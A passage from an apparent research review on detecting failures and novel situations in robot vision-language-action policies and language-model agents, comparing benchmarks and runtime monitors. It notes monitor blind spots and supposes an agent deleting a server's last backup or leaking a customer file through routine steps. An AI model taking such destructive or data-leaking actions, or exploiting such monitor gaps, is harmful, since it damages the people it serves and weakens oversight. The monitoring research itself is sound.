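| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Overall | 15.6% | 69.6% |

Three of the kitchen cases have rough counterparts among the seven changes, but the weakened motor has none. New backgrounds resemble the repainted walls, and OpenVLA-OFT performed well with them. It did worst from new starting positions, which resemble the unvisited corner. Changes of layout are the closest to the vase, but a run counts as a success if the robot completes the task, even if it knocks things over.

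Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, about two percentage points above π0.5, and 96.2% from new starting positions. Changes in viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another recent model, which succeeded in 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO runs and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus runs without extra training.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on the original benchmark largely reflect memorisation, because the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks. In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) tested π0 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, on *LIBERO-PRO*'s altered versions of the benchmark. The table averages their results over four groups of tasks, with 120 runs for each entry.

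| Change | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 75% |
| Objects | 87% | 52% |
| Wording of the instruction | 85% | 74% |
| Environment | 41% | 21% |
| Task | 6% | 2% |
| Positions of objects | 4% | 0% |

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), one model succeeded in every run under some of the 22 test settings but in only 3.3% of runs under another. An average across settings can hide such large differences.

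### When the image predicts the instruction

The robustness to new wording may mean that the models interpret paraphrases correctly, or that the instruction has little effect on their actions. The second explanation would also account for their failures when the task changes.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe how training can produce the second result. Developers often record many demonstrations of one task in one scene, so the image alone predicts the instruction. Let ℓ be the instruction, v the image and a the action. Then

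I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If a scene has four equally common tasks, this uncertainty is two bits. If it has only one, both sides are zero, and a policy can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without using the instruction.

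Lian and colleagues tested how far a policy could get this way by training a model on images with the instructions masked.

| Test | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| SimplerEnv (visually new scenes) | 55.2% | near 0% |

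LIBERO Goal is different because the same arrangement of objects appears with several tasks, so the images don't reveal the task. The ordinary model must have used its instructions there. These results show that a policy can pass many tests without instructions, but they don't show that ordinary VLAs ignore the instructions they are given.

The problem resembles the one in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. If every demonstration in the coffee robot's kitchen shows it making coffee, the data don't determine whether it should follow the scene or the instruction. If it is asked for tea, it may make coffee, and a detector that uses only the camera images would detect nothing unusual.

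Lian and colleagues' remedy adds a training objective that rewards the model when its internal action features carry information about the instruction that the image doesn't provide. This raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5% without new data.

### Actions recalled from training

A diffusion policy generates a robot's movement by gradually removing noise from a random sequence of actions. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that such a policy, when trained on a small number of demonstrations, works much like a lookup table, finding the training image closest to the current one in its learned representation and recalling the actions that went with it. Even when the researchers showed such a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it output an action sequence from its training data.

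A monitor that checked only whether each planned movement looked normal would therefore have accepted the response to a picture of a cat. The paper's alternative, the Action Lookup Table, performs the search explicitly. It encodes the current image, finds the nearest training image and returns that image's actions, or raises a flag if the nearest image is too far away. The boundary is based on distance, as in the data-based view, so the encoder determines whether new paint or a new vase counts as far from the training data.

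The hypothesis concerns policies trained on few demonstrations, and large VLAs may behave differently. Still, π0 fails almost completely when objects move, as one would expect from a policy that reproduces memorised movements instead of adapting them.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLS* that failures of this kind rarely come from missing motor skills. In their method, a general vision-language model identifies the relevant objects and writes a small program that scores how well a proposed movement suits the objects' positions. The score steers the movement while the frozen policy is generating it. This raised success on LIBERO-PRO by up to 13%. Knowledge from broad pretraining can thus partly make up for narrow tuning data, at least if a component other than the policy applies it.

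### Detectors with and without examples of failure

*SAFE* (2025) is one of two methods from that year that have become common baselines for detecting failures while a robot is running. It records a VLA's internal features during successful and failed runs, and trains a small network on them to predict how likely the current run is to fail. Its central claim is that these features contain signs of failure that are similar across tasks, so the detector can work on tasks it was not trained on.

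Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous. FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns only from successful runs and treats departures from them as signs of possible failure. It uses conformal prediction to set thresholds that vary over the course of a run. In simulation, its best balanced accuracies averaged about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing gives 50%.

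Izzo and colleagues compared SAFE, their own detector, and logpZO, a score from FAIL-Detect that estimates how common the current observation's features are in successful runs. The false-alarm columns give the share of successful runs that each detector would have stopped.

| Detector | LIBERO: failures caught | LIBERO: false alarms | LIBERO-PRO: failures caught | LIBERO-PRO: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
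| logpZO | 55% | 24% | 75% | 25% |
| SAFE | 70% | 18% | 90% | 11% |
| Izzo and colleagues | 80% | 12% | 95% | 8% |

The pure novelty score detected barely half of the failures on ordinary LIBERO, where the situations are mostly familiar. It did better on LIBERO-PRO, where a change to the task often causes the failure. SAFE outperformed it on both, as expected of a detector trained on failures. But Izzo and colleagues ran this comparison to evaluate their own method, so its lead over the baselines needs independent confirmation.

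### Deciding before the robot moves

Their detector makes its decision from the first camera image and the instruction. It takes features of both from the VLA's backbone, compresses them to 64 numbers and measures the distance to the nearest of three clusters of familiar cases. A small network then converts the distance into one of three decisions:

- **Act**: carry out the task.
- **Think**: ask the backbone to describe the scene and infer intermediate steps, add the answer to the instruction, and measure the distance again.
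- **Abstain**: decline the task.

After thinking, the robot acts only if the case now counts as familiar. The distance is a novelty score, but Izzo and colleagues trained the decisions on the outcomes of earlier runs, so the boundary depends on what the policy can handle, as model scope does. They had few real examples of partly novel cases, so they created training examples for "Think" by blending the features of successes and failures. Accuracy on these blends is therefore weak evidence that the detector recognises cases where reasoning can help the robot succeed, and the success rates are better evidence.

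Over 720 simulated runs with each model, the procedure added 23 successes for SmolVLA and 48 for π0, and 641 of the 682 abstentions prevented a failure. This proportion is high partly because the tests included runs in which objects moved or the task changed, and the models nearly always failed those. A rule that declined every such run would also have been right nearly every time.

Changes to the environment are more informative, because π0 succeeded without help in 41% of those runs. The detector rejected 51 of the 120 runs, and 48 of these would have failed.

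Izzo and colleagues tested partly novel tasks on a real robot arm by adding unfamiliar objects as distractions. Success rose from 37% to 50%. The detector declined 15 of these 30 runs, four of them unnecessarily. Thinking delayed the first movement by about 1.6 seconds. A decision made at the start of a run can't respond to later changes, such as a motor that weakens halfway through.

### Inconsistent plans and internal warnings

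*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a novelty score with a second signal, the disagreement between successive plans. The novelty score is the distance between the VLA's last-layer features and those of the tuning data, scaled by the features' usual spread. The second signal doesn't measure novelty. For example, one plan might put the gripper 10 centimetres left of the cup half a second from now, and the next might put it 14 centimetres left at the same moment. The detector divides this disagreement by the extent of the planned movement, then averages the result over time because a single change of plan is often harmless. Neither signal requires examples of failure.

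The table shows some of the results as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of runs that fail for a detector that guesses at random.

| Test | Novelty score | Plan consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Real blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Real kitchen, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
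| Real drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Real drawer, π0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Plan consistency was usually the better predictor, especially when the robot made jerky movements. The novelty score tended to do better when the robot repeated the same failed action or fell back on a default movement, because its plans were then consistent. The novelty score also gave earlier warnings with X-VLA in simulation. Combining the two made the detector more dependable across tasks, though often less accurate than the better signal alone.

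Both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the scene looks familiar and the plans are consistent. This could happen if the coffee robot made coffee when asked for tea.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for signs of failure inside OpenVLA. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the model's successful runs from 57 to 17 out of 100. They trained a linear classifier on the activity of one internal layer to recognise the last steps before a failure, which reached an AUROC of 0.972 within the failed runs. A measure of how much the actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

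The high figure is hard to interpret because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed. When the camera image shifted sideways instead, the same classifier scored only 0.689. It also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on unaltered images, although warnings were active for less than 3% of steps. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy often failed on unaltered images too.

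Changing the colours produced no failures in 100 runs, so those runs couldn't be used to test the classifier. The lack of failures is puzzling, given that there were 43 with unaltered images.

### Detecting a shift and predicting a failure

Novelty scores can predict failure almost as well as failure predictors when a shift nearly always causes failure. When the outcome is uncertain, current evidence favours failure predictors. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, using separate detectors for novelty and failure.

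OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of 1,400 runs on ten LIBERO tasks altered in seven ways, with 200 runs for each kind of change. One classifier, which used the first image and the instruction to decide whether anything had changed, reached an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.818 for the distance to the nearest familiar example. But it had trained on examples of all seven kinds of change, so it might do worse on a new kind.

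The classifier caught every change of camera position, and 77.5% of those runs failed. It caught only 61% of changes to the layout of objects, and 27.5% of those runs failed. At these two extremes, the change that was easier to detect was also more harmful. Overall, 51% of the altered runs it flagged ended in failure, compared with 21% of those it missed.

A second classifier predicted failure from the robot's commands, the type of change and an average of the VLA's internal features over the run so far. The table compares the two classifiers on the altered runs, assuming each alarm had stopped the robot. The last row counts any alarm from step 10 to step 60.

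| Reason for stopping | Failures caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected at the start | 93% | 77% |
| Failure predicted at step 60 | 71% | 13% |
| Failure predicted at any step up to 60 | 84% | 51% |

Shift detection catches more failures than the failure predictor, but only by stopping most of the runs that would have succeeded. The failure predictor is far more selective if it is used only once, at step 60. Much of this advantage disappears if the robot stops at the first alarm, because false alarms accumulate over a run.

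The failure predictor is also less accurate early in a run. Its AUROC was 0.685 after 10 steps, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60, and a fifth of the successful runs had finished before step 90. A robot can cause damage well before then. An early novelty check could therefore still help, for instance by making the robot move more slowly until the failure predictor has enough evidence.

At step 60, Zhu and colleagues' predictor outperformed SAFE, which scored 0.806. Like Izzo and colleagues, they compared SAFE with their own method, and both comparisons used variants of LIBERO. Zhu and colleagues tested new combinations of task and change but no new kinds of change. It remains unclear how well a failure predictor works under a change unlike any in its training runs.

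### What counts as new for a language-model agent

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions by writing text, such as commands for a computer or messages to people. Novelty is even harder to define for these agents than for robots, because their pretraining text covers almost every subject and outsiders rarely have access to it. Looking for exact repeats is no more useful here than it was for long histories of actions, since nearly every long text is new.

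Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a server. The agent lists the folders, finds one called "old" and prepares to delete it. Such commands are common in writing about computers, so a detector that scored them individually would not flag them as unusual. The deletion is dangerous only if the folder contains the company's last backup.

All four views of "outside" apply to this case, but some are easier to use than others. Similarity to the training data is difficult to measure when the data are secret. A software update that altered a command's effect would count as a change in the environment's rules, and an agent might notice it by comparing the expected output with the actual one. Whether the agent can handle the task depends on whether success means only freeing space or also keeping the backup intact. The view that training leaves the right action undetermined fits best, because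 deleting the folder is right on some servers and disastrous on others.

As with the coffee robot's second cup, the novelty can also lie in the sequence rather than in any single step. Reading a customer file, compressing it and sending it to an outside address are each routine, but together they may leak private data. Detecting such cases requires looking at the whole trajectory. Zhu and colleagues' robot monitor partly does this by averaging internal features over the run. Removing that average lowered its AUROC at step 60 from 0.850 to 0.791. The same approach could be tried on language-model agents, but a simple average gives little weight to the order of events, which matters when, for example, an agent checks for a backup after deleting a folder instead of before.

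### Confidence and permission to quit

Language models have some ability to recognise questions they can't answer. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, Plaut and colleagues (2025) studied the probabilities that models assign to their answers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct. Plaut and colleagues found that pretrained models are well calibrated, but that the later training that turns them into chat assistants breaks the calibration.

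The probabilities still helped predict which answers were correct, just as an overconfident classifier's probabilities can help separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This evidence concerns single questions with a fixed list of answers. An agent's task may involve hundreds of steps, and a confident choice at each step doesn't guarantee that the whole plan is sensible.

Recognising a risk is also of little use unless the agent responds to it. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) found in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* that language-model agents tend to keep acting even when there is danger. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent could ask an expert that had trained on the new levels, but language-model agents have no obvious equivalent. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore tested quitting, by adding instructions that allowed the agents to quit and told them to do so if they couldn't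 rule out negative consequences.

This raised the average safety score by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The added passage contained no information about particular tasks, so the agents must already have been able to identify some of the risky ones. If they had quit more often at random, helpfulness would probably have fallen further. The averages don't measure how many dangerous situations the agents still failed to recognise.

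Bonagiri and colleagues' passage is about risk rather than novelty, so an agent can respond to it without deciding whether a situation resembles its training data. But quitting has a drawback, as it did for the coffee robot. If the agent quit on the company's server, the disk would stay full, even though the agent could first have looked inside the folder with one harmless command.
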